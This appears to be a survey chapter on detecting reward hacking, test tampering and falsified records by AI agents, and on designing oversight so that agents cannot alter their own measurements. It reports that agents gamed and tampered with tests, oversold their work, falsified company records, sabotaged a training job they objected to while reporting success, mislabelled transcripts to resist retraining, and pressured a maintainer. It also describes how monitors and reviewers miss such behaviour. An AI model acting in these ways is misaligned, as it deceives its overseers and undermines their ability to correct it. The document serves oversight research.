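Gabor and colleagues used EvilGenie to compare held-out tests, detection of edits to the test files, and a language model acting as a judge. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit everything there. The judge read the problem and the final solution, but not the tests.

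They counted two behaviours as cheating: hard-coding expected answers (gaming) and changing the tests (tampering). A third category covered partial solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs correctly but prints 0 for all large ones.

| Detector | What it flagged | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 submissions: 7 cheats, 3 partial solutions and 4 honest attempts | About as many cheats as it caught |
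| Edits to test files | 6 submissions: 1 edit and 5 deletions | Every hard-coded answer |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 cheats, with 3 false alarms | 2 of 12 cheats |

The first two rows cover submissions from OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The last row covers the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code.

The held-out tests flagged honest programs that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. They missed some cheats that had already failed the visible tests, but those cheats matter less to a score because they didn't earn a pass. They also missed three partial solutions by Claude Code that passed every visible and held-out test. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

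File-edit detection flagged six submissions, all from Gemini, but found no undeserved passes. In five, Gemini deleted test files after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution was also correct under the original script.

Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. All but one of GPT-5's errors as a judge were on these problems. On the other 145, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cheats. There were only 12 cheats in total, so the differences among the better judges mean little.

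People reviewed the 27 submissions that an automatic check had flagged or that GPT-5 had called partial solutions even though they passed every test. They only spot-checked the rest and assumed those were honest. A cheat that no detector noticed would not count as a miss, so the judges may be less reliable than they look. Contest problems are also short. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, working with more complex tasks, found a higher false-alarm rate than they did (4.6% compared with 1%) and the same miss rate (16.7%).

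### Measurements that contradict one another

Held-out tests need a program that can be run, and a judge needs a solution it can understand. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what an overseer could do when neither is available. They built four text datasets in which each example describes a series of actions and includes several measurements of the result.

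Each dataset has a trusted part, with examples simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right, and an untrusted part, with harder examples. Tampering has occurred in some of the untrusted examples, but the overseer doesn't know which. When every measurement indicates success, the detector has to distinguish real positives, where the outcome occurred, from fake positives, where it did not.

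In the simplest dataset, short programs act on a list that initially contains a diamond. The measurements are the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list. In one fake positive, the program removes the diamond, leaves a rock of equal hardness and falsifies the other two readings. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that must convince an auditor it has met a profit target, texts that a model rewrites under certain conditions, and functions with their test results.

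The most successful method relied on failed tampering. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's summary of the work, gives the example of two cameras watching a vault. If an AI hacks only one of them, the recordings contradict each other. If it hacks both perfectly, the recordings show nothing wrong. The method therefore works in two steps:

- Train a language model to predict the measurements from the description of the actions.
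- Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.

The probe should also recognise fake positives if the model's internal activity looks similar whether tampering fails or succeeds. Roger and colleagues used the same measure of separation as Luo and colleagues did for Robometer, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. The probe scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. It beat the simplest methods on the rewritten texts, but no method beat the simplest ones on the functions, the dataset closest to real programming work. Neither the rewritten texts nor the functions include failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, so the probe had less to learn from.

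Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the probe experiment and got 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that small differences in training explain the increase, and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted examples and pushes them to disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns whether the measurements report a diamond and the other whether the diamond is there. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds without using the untrusted measurements, so it might help against an agent that leaves no failed tampering attempts.

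EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports less encouraging results with a related technique, detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. Outside arithmetic tasks, these detectors worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B.

Roger and colleagues built the tampering in the Redwood datasets into fixed examples, so no agent was trying to evade the detector. They recommended testing their methods against agents with a reason to avoid detection. The absence of such agents is a serious gap, because the agents in REALab learned to tamper undetected once Uesato and colleagues trained them against a detector.

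### What transcripts reveal

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators must study each run's inputs, actions and outputs as well as its score. They think better benchmarks alone will not be enough, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent might find.

They recommend that evaluators first decide what they want to learn, since that determines which errors matter. A search for deleted databases, for example, should miss as few cases as possible, because people can easily dismiss false alarms. Evaluators should then make sure the log contains everything a reviewer needs, including the full instructions. They should check a model's labels against human ones, preferably on runs they did not use to develop the criteria. Finally, they should compare how often the behaviour occurs in passed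 and failed runs, because cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs does little to inflate a score.

Log analysis can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customers' requests under an airline's written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictions with the policy, ambiguous instructions and database errors. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model would solve five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both shares equal about 10 tasks, so models had almost never solved the faulty tasks reliably. Kirgis and colleagues had started their search with tasks that nearly every model failed, so the result depends on their manual check that those tasks were faulty and not just hard.

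Reviewers can rarely read every transcript by hand. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts, many dozens of printed pages long. CAISI used language models to search its own transcripts, and people then confirmed each successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. GPT-5 and o3 accounted for all four Cybench solutions found online, and o4-mini accounted for all five SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests without a real fix.

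Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses worked. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, with different numbers of runs per model, so the counts can't be used to rank the models. CAISI also warns that its search may have missed some cases.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI improved its search for cheating. The models it used as reviewers flagged too much at first, such as every use of the internet, so CAISI narrowed the criteria after people had read the results. It also combined the verdicts of several models and gave them examples of what did and did not count as cheating. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI also gave them the intended solution, because many hacking challenges hide the secret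 string in ways that look suspicious. Clearer rules in the agent's instructions also reduced false alarms.

CAISI suggests discarding runs in which an agent cheated if there are few, and counting them as failures if there are many. Counting them as failures is safer in both cases, for the same reason as with robot trials where the sensors disagree.

### Evidence that the agent wrote

The agent writes most of a transcript, which is a reason to doubt a reviewer that relies on it. The agent may leave out its real reasons or describe a shortcut as ordinary work. It could also address the reviewing model directly, for instance by telling it in a code comment to report no cheating.

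There is good reason to doubt an agent's description of its own conduct. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating in hacking challenges tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. When UK AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for its cheating, because it decides when to reason in writing.

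An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. A reviewer should use the agent's reasoning to find cheating, but should not clear a run because the reasoning looks innocent.

Other parts of a transcript depend less on the agent's honesty. Kirgis and colleagues separate a log into what the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model each produced. The model chooses its commands, but the software records them and the environment normally produces the results. If the agent downloads the published solution, the download appears in the log however the agent describes it. An evaluator could therefore have one reviewer read only the commands and their results, and another read the whole transcript. This works only if the record is accurate, and METR found falsified tool calls in the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

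File fingerprints, regrading and held-out tests avoid the problem because they do not require reading the agent's text. Gabor and colleagues mention this as an advantage of held-out tests over judges. These checks miss other kinds of cheating, so an evaluator needs transcript review as well.

Kirgis and colleagues also address the broader objection that a reviewing model may be as unreliable as the agent it reviews. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is far easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. This is a good reason to expect useful reviewers, but measuring how good a particular reviewer is requires comparing its judgements with human labels.

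### How many runs to check

Suppose that tampering occurs in a share p of all runs, and that a check recognises it with probability d. If an evaluator checks n runs chosen at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

If tampering occurs in 2% of runs and the check detects every case, an evaluator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of detecting tampering at least once, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If the check detects only half of all cases, the chance with 149 runs falls to about 78%, and the evaluator needs 299 runs to reach 95%.

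Finding no tampering is also weaker evidence when the check is imperfect. After 149 clean results from a perfect check, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that tampering occurs in no more than about 2% of runs. If the check catches only half of tampered runs, that limit rises to about 4%.

Repeating a weak check on the same runs is less efficient than checking new runs. If each check independently catches half of all tampering, two checks on the same run catch three-quarters of it. The evaluator would need 199 runs checked twice, or 398 checks, compared with 299 runs checked once. If the check always misses one kind of tampering, repeating it won't catch that kind, and the evaluator needs a different check.

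The evaluator can reduce the work by checking only the runs that pass. If 40% of runs pass and all the tampered runs are among them, tampering accounts for 5% of passes, and 59 perfect checks are enough, as with the robot arm. But the evaluator would then miss failed tampering attempts, which can give early warning of a weak point in the grader.

A model can also screen every run before people read the suspicious ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs were tampered with, a model with the error rates that METR found would flag about 17 of them, along with about 45 honest runs. People who read those 62 transcripts would find about 17 cases of tampering, whereas 62 transcripts chosen at random would contain only one or two.

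About three tampered runs remain among the 938 that the model did not flag. People would have to read roughly 590 of the unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A smaller random sample is still worth reading, because it can reveal a screening model that misses most of the tampering.

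## Measuring outcomes when agents do real work

An evaluator usually chooses the agent's task, knows the right answer and decides when the run ends. An operator who uses the same agent for real work often has none of these advantages. There is no answer key for a new software feature or a customer's complaint, and the result may take weeks to appear. The agent may also need to write to the systems that record its performance, such as an issue tracker, where it could close an issue without fixing anything. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, counts the issue tracker, the automated test service and the deployment system as part of a coding agent's environment.

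Operators tend to rely on whatever is easy to count. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that once agents write more code than developers can review, oversight depends on automated tests alone. But in METR's *Research Update* (2025), changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of real issues, and none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. That model is now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. An agent can still pass the tests without finishing the job whenever the tests cover only part of what a maintainer needs.

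### Overstated success in real coding sessions

When there is no answer key, the agent's own report is often the first evidence anyone sees. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimated how often such reports mislead, using about 8,600 sessions of real work. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. The rest came from coding agents used at Transluce, where Zhang works, a research organisation that also makes software for analysing transcripts.

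An agent oversells its work if a reasonable user who read only its messages would think the work better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. For example, it might report that tests pass when it never ran them, or leave an error out of its summary. Overselling need not be intentional, and an agent that names the specific thing it could not check is not overselling. A case is severe if the agent's conduct is flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences are serious, such as untested code being deployed.

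Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript by comparing the agent's claims with the recorded commands and results. Zhang and the Transluce team refined the judge's instructions by testing them on 100 random sessions and comparing some verdicts with human labels. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, and revised the instructions after reviewing the disagreements.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 internal sessions. In one session, an agent removed a failing test it had not managed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. The two collections have different users and tasks, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

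The method probably misses some severe cases. The team tuned it to avoid false alarms, and the judge had to treat a case as not severe when the transcript left doubt. Omissions were hard to spot because finding one meant checking the whole transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only the cases already flagged as severe, so it could not find any the judge overlooked. Users' reactions were ambiguous evidence, since some sessions ended early and some users withdrew their complaints.

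The SWE-chat figure also describes mostly Claude models, which produced about 95% of the labelled responses in that collection, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A Claude model therefore judged mainly other Claude models.

Tang and colleagues also counted milder cases. They searched 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had misreported the state of its work in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes they found, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions. The share of episodes with misreporting grew over time, even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent. The method relies on developers' objections, so it misses every false report that a developer believed or silently corrected.

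Neither study measures how often the work itself was wrong. An agent may claim that the tests pass without checking and still be right, or it may report honestly on code that has an undiscovered bug.

### Altered records in simulated companies

An agent that keeps an organisation's records can also falsify them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in simulations published by Anthropic. The companies and files were invented, and a model played the people.

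In one scenario, the founder of a start-up that is closing asks an agent on his laptop to tidy the company's financial records, which list a $35,000 payment to him. In one run, GPT-5.5 replaced that line with a general reserve for closing costs, although it later refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. A judge model counted the runs in which an agent created or changed a lasting record in a way that could hide evidence against the founder. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The agents were doing what the founder asked, so the records needed protection from him as well as from the agents.

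In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was put in charge of a training experiment it had objected to. In one run it secretly replaced the experiment's input with zeros, which left the model unchanged, and reported that the job had completed successfully. The job's logs supported this report because the program had run without an error. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, and in one variant it also fabricated the measurements the team expected. In a separate simulation of a security job, it made unauthorised changes and forged a colleague's name as the approver.

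These rates can't be used to rank the models or predict what happens in real companies, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, adjusted them against particular models and ran each model only 20 times. Gemini also generated text saying it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the training experiment.

### Three deployments

The table shows how an operator could measure three kinds of agent without relying on records that the agent controls.

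| Agent and usual measure | Outcome | Agent's routes to the measure | Independent source | Who holds its credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: tests in the repository it edits | The software does what its users need | Changing or skipping tests; changing the settings that run them; misleading the reviewer | Approved tests in a separate repository; later bug reports | A platform team |
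| Customer-service agent: closed tickets and ratings | The customer's problem is solved | Closing tickets early; influencing who gives a rating and what they say | Repeat contacts and refunds; interviews with randomly chosen customers | The finance and customer-research teams |
| Operations agent: number of alerts | The service works for its users | Raising alert thresholds; silencing alerts; marking incidents as resolved | Test transactions from outside the company; errors reported by customers' apps | A reliability team, through an outside monitoring service |

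A coding agent often needs to edit tests, because new features require new ones. The operator can let it propose tests without letting it decide which ones count. When the agent submits a change, the test service runs the new code with the approved tests and settings and ignores the agent's versions. If the change makes an old test obsolete, the agent proposes a replacement, which a person must approve before it takes effect. The submitted code can still interfere with tests that run beside it, so important checks also need a separate grader.

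Held-out tests should cover more than the visible ones do. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features to imitate real use.

The coding agent also needs its own account. If it works under a developer's login, it may be able to approve its own change, and the record will show a human approval. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that links each agent session to the code it produced. The delivery platform would reject any change without a valid record. Both authors work for JFrog, a software company, and they report no results from using the design in practice.

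A customer-service agent can close a ticket without solving the customer's problem. Suppose agent A closes 95% of its tickets and agent B closes 85%, but 30% of A's closed cases come back with the same problem within 14 days, compared with 10% of B's. A has then solved at most 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of its cases and B at most 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%, so ranking the agents by closed tickets puts them in the wrong order.

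An agent that chooses who can rate it may raise its score. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and everyone who receives a survey answers it. An agent that sends the survey to all the satisfied customers but only half of the others will report 600 satisfied customers out of 800, or 75% instead of 60%. Separate software should therefore send the surveys.

Counts of repeat contacts can miss failures, because an unhelpful agent may discourage customers from trying again. To find these failures, staff can phone a random sample of customers who did not come back. They should draw the sample from records of orders or incoming calls, since the agent's tickets will not include complaints it never recorded.

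An operations agent needs to edit alert rules because many alerts are false alarms. A drop in alerts may mean that the service has improved or that the agent has turned off useful warnings. To tell these apart, the operator can run a frozen copy of the original rules on a system the agent can't change. If the agent's alerts fall from 50 a week to 10 while the frozen rules still produce 48, the edits account for 38 of the drop of 40. A person then has to judge whether those edits were justified.

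Test transactions measure the service more directly. A program outside the company's network might place a small order every minute and check that it goes through. An agent that can recognise these orders could give them better service than real customers get, so the operator should compare the results with errors that customers' apps report straight to the monitoring service.

### Separation of duties, delayed checks and inspections

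Organisations have long divided financial duties so that the person who makes a payment does not also approve it or keep the accounts. For an agent, this separation of duties means that nobody who does the work or takes credit for it can change the record used to measure it. The rule also covers the agent's user and manager, so a dishonest founder can neither edit the accounts nor have his agent edit them.

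Giving the record to a second agent achieves little if both agents use the same administrator account. A reviewing model may also misreport because of how its report will be used. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused its instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed those instructions. When told that the correct label would help to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 27.8% with no stated consequence and 16.7% when the stated consequence was reversed.

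A stricter definition of the labels lowered the rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model then usually gave no valid label. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. An operator who relies on a reviewing model should define the labels strictly, let the model abstain, and avoid telling it how the labels will be used.

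Operators need to fix the waiting period for delayed checks in advance. If customers have 14 days to come back, a ticket closed yesterday has had little time to fail, and counting it makes the agent look better than it is. The bias is largest for an agent whose workload is growing, because more of its tickets are recent. Long waits make the cause of a bug harder to trace, because other people may have changed the same code by the time it appears. A record linking sessions to code changes helps with this.

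Another delayed measure is how much of an agent's work people keep. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat that found only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved versions. This is a crude measure of quality because developers also discard working code when they change their minds.

Random inspection can find failures that nobody complains about. The operator should select the cases after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take extra care with the ones staff will inspect.

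### People whom the agent can persuade

Customers, users and reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, so their answers are a valuable measure of an agent's success. But the agent may control how those answers reach the record, and it can influence what people say.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a real session in which the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent treated the empty answers as decisions and saved a document listing choices the user had never made. The user only found out afterwards and asked where the answers had come from. To prevent this, the operator can send people's answers straight to a log that the agent can read but not edit.

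An agent may also pressure someone who judges its work unfavorably. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

Gentler influence is harder to detect. In another of the simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 could not send a safety concern outside the company. It gave a hesitant colleague the evidence, reminded her what was at stake and helped write the message she eventually posted. It also told her she did not have to act. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic test for this pattern, because each step could look reasonable by itself. A model played the colleague, so the case does not show how well the same approach would work on a person.

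Operators can make an agent's persuasion less effective by asking customers about facts. A customer's answer about whether a refund arrived is harder to influence than how satisfied they feel, and the finance team can check it. Someone other than the agent should ask, preferably a few days after the conversation. A code reviewer can examine the change and the test results and record a verdict before reading the agent's explanation. The explanation may still be useful, but if the reviewer changes the verdict after reading it, the change will be on record.

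### Which logs the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to Mondaq's summary, these include some systems in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that use in one of these fields does not by itself make a system high-risk. Most ordinary coding and customer-service agents would probably not be high-risk, but an operations agent that helps run an electricity grid might be.

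The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must build in this ability. Providers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor its operation. Other laws may set a different period.

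None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text. For the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

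The Act does not expressly require logs to be protected from the agent itself. Article 12 contains no rule against altering them. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but an agent that edits its own log is not a third party. The Act's explanatory text on cybersecurity, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also refers to malicious third parties.

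A regulator could still argue that the duty follows indirectly. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that the agent can rewrite may not provide it. Article 15 also requires resilience to faults within the system. This interpretation is reasonable, but the wording does not settle whether the duty exists.

Technical standards may be more specific. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft international standard that calls for secure storage of logs and for rules on who may read, write or delete them. An operator could apply those rules to agents as well as people. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final.

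Some guidance already goes further than Article 12. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes alerts for attempts to tamper with the logging system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on tamper-evident records. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most current agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite.

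## What separation costs

Moving a log or a grader out of an agent's reach takes extra machines, running time and human labor. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured both the extra running time and the tampering that the protection prevented.

### Two routes to a false score

Their agents work as machine-learning engineers. Each episode starts in a fresh workspace with a training script, an evaluation script and data divided into training, validation and test sets. The agent can propose edits to any file. Software then applies them, trains a model and reports its score on the test set. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, recognising objects in images and classifying sentences by sentiment.

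An agent can inflate the score in two ways. It can edit the evaluation script to report a better number, which Atinafu and Cohen call evaluator tampering. It can also cause data leakage by making the training script read the test data, so that the model learns the answers to its own test. To detect tampering, the software checks whether the evaluation script has changed and whether the reported score matches a trusted one. It also logs the files that training opens, to detect leakage.

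Atinafu and Cohen compared four protection settings. The first left everything editable. The second locked the evaluator by computing the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation script outside the workspace, though the agent could still edit its own copy. The third blocked access to the test data during training, and the fourth combined both. In each setting they ran a scripted attack that always tried both to tamper with the evaluator and to read the test data, and ordinary agents told only to improve the score. Two small language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen chat model, gave the same tampering and leakage rates.

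| Setting | Scripted attack: tampering succeeded | Scripted attack: leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents: tampering succeeded | Ordinary agents: added running time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything editable | 100% | 100% | 50% | Baseline |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | Roughly 25–31% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% | A few percent |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% | Roughly 25–31% |

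Locking the evaluator doesn't prevent leakage. A model that has seen the test answers can still get a high score, and the evaluator will have calculated it correctly, but the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new data. Blocking access to the test data keeps the model from learning the answers, but an agent that can edit the evaluation script can make it report 99% for any model. An evaluator therefore needs restrictions on both what the agent can read and what it can change.

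The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often other agents would tamper. Two agent designs each produced half of the ordinary episodes, so one may have tampered almost every time and the other almost never. Both language models are also small and old. The logs contain no leakage attempts by the ordinary agents, but the logging could miss files opened by a separate program that the training script started.

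The added running time depends on what the agent does. With a control agent that edited nothing, both protections together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase with ordinary agents to the extra evaluations they trigger, each of which includes a trusted check. An evaluator who needs only a final score could avoid much of this added time by running the trusted check once, at the end. In SplitBench, where grading starts after the agent has stopped, Houlamy and colleagues found almost no difference in how long agents worked. The median attempt by Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 157 seconds, compared with 152 under the original benchmarks.

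### Fresh environments and virtual machines

A fresh sandbox starts quickly if the evaluator has prepared it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large software packages on a machine that had none of the files. It took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot with one of the packages already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An evaluator who reuses a snapshot for several agents has to take it before any of them runs, because a later snapshot may contain something an agent left behind.

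At large scale, storage and memory matter more than the start-up time of a single sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. One of the platform's servers has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 small virtual machines. Virtual machines may therefore need about four times as many servers, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds of sandbox do different work.

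In one week, the platform's sandboxes drew on more than 130 terabytes of environment files, far more than one server can hold. When 8,192 containers started in a burst on a test cluster, the whole job took over an hour if every environment was copied in full. Fetching files only when a container needed them cut this to about 35 minutes, as fast as when all the files were already on the servers.

Putting the supervising software in its own virtual machine can add little to the time an agent takes to complete a task. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks and logs its file and network access in another. Over 12 tasks, the average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local processing took 33% longer, but most of each task was spent waiting for the language model, which the second virtual machine does not slow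 down. The tests ran on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware.

Starting the machines also adds a delay. In tests described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), an ordinary virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to boot. Cryptographic checks that each component was the expected one took another 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though an operator can store and reuse many of the results.

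### Storing logs

Text logs take up little space. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for recording the work of coding agents, condensed about five months of one developer's sessions from 76.1 MB of transcripts into a 15.2 MB hash-chained log. A laptop verified the whole chain in about a third of a second. In *AuditWeave* (2026), adding an entry to a hash chain took 22 microseconds. That is 93 times as long as adding one without a hash, but still negligible compared with a language model call.

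Waiting for an outside service to confirm an entry takes time. When Abdollahi and colleagues required such a confirmation before each new encrypted web connection, it delayed each connection by about a quarter of a second. Tasks opened an average of 14.6 connections, so the delays totaled 3.8 seconds per task.

A single command can also produce an enormous log. An agent on DeepSeek's platform ran one that prints the same line endlessly, and the recorded output grew to tens of gigabytes. A size limit would have prevented this, but the recorder should then mark where it cut the output. Otherwise an agent could hide something important by first printing enough text to reach the limit.

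*Soei*'s log is small partly because it leaves out all prompts, messages, commands and file contents. A reviewer can use it to check whether the agent tested its code after the last edit, but not to find out where a copied answer came from. Tracing the source requires the full transcript, which is far more sensitive.

### Privacy and security of stored logs

In *Soei*'s raw transcripts, 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Agents repeated them in their own messages and put them into commands. A filter that ran before storage kept all of them out of the condensed log.

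Removing personal data is harder when the evidence depends on it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated workflows that process customers' records and introduced faults, such as selecting the wrong customer. A repair program then worked from different versions of the log. With the full log, all 210 faulty runs ended with the correct output. When a common kind of redaction replaced email addresses and other identifiers with placeholders, only 140 did, because the program could no longer determine which customer the records belonged to. Yet a matching program could still identify the requested customer in 225 of 240 runs, because traces of the identifiers remained elsewhere in the log.

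Pseudonyms that stayed the same within a run but changed between runs worked much better. The repair program again succeeded in all 210 runs, and the matching program identified nobody. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, with or without pseudonyms. Real logs may reveal more, because the customers here were invented and the pseudonym software was given the forms their identifiers could take.

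*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. It calls for limits on who may read the logs, for what purpose and for how long. Enforcing a time limit by deleting entries would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, avoids this by calculating the chain from digests of the content, so it can erase the content later and still verify the chain. Nobody can reread the evidence once it is erased, so the operator should keep it for as long as someone might dispute a result.

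Collecting logs in one place also gives intruders a single valuable target. In May 2026, hackers broke into a cloud account at Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI systems. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the hackers probably gained access to the keys customers use for paid access to AI models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the company 302.ai left more than 144,000 AI chat logs exposed without effective access controls, though nobody has confirmed that an attacker read them.

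A blog note by Foma (2026) recounts Cursor's description of an attack that used agent logs. The attacker copied a store of coding-agent transcripts, found working credentials in a few of them and used those credentials to get into internal systems. Operators can reduce this risk by never giving the agent the credentials. SplitBench's relay keeps the model provider's key from the agent, so the key cannot end up in the agent's transcript.

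### Sensors, engineering and reviewers

For physical sensors, most of the running cost is likely to be staff time. Suppose a technician who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking the drawer's rail sensor against a ruler before every 100 trials, and two minutes resolving each of the three trials in which the sensors disagree. Those 16 minutes cost $16, or 16 cents a trial. A second camera adds its purchase price and more disagreements to resolve, and it helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

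Separating a software grader from the code it tests takes engineering work up front. Converting a task to SplitBench cost about $10, but that price depended on a shortcut. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the results of these tests as the benchmark's own software reports them, because converting each test would have been expensive. Submitted code could therefore break an existing feature and forge the results to hide it. It could not pass through forgery alone, because SplitBench still checks the requested feature properly.

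Human review is expensive and can miss most alterations. Dai and colleagues had 20 people look for alterations in agents' logs, with three people reading each log. By majority vote, they caught 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. Automatic comparison with an outside ledger did far better, and each new log format needed only 15 to 26 lines of code on top of about 230 shared lines. People still have to judge the cases that software flags. If they spend 15 minutes on each of 62 flagged runs out of 1,000, the review takes 15.5 hours and, at $60 an hour, costs $930, or 93 cents for each of the 1,000 runs.

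### Tests that resemble real use less

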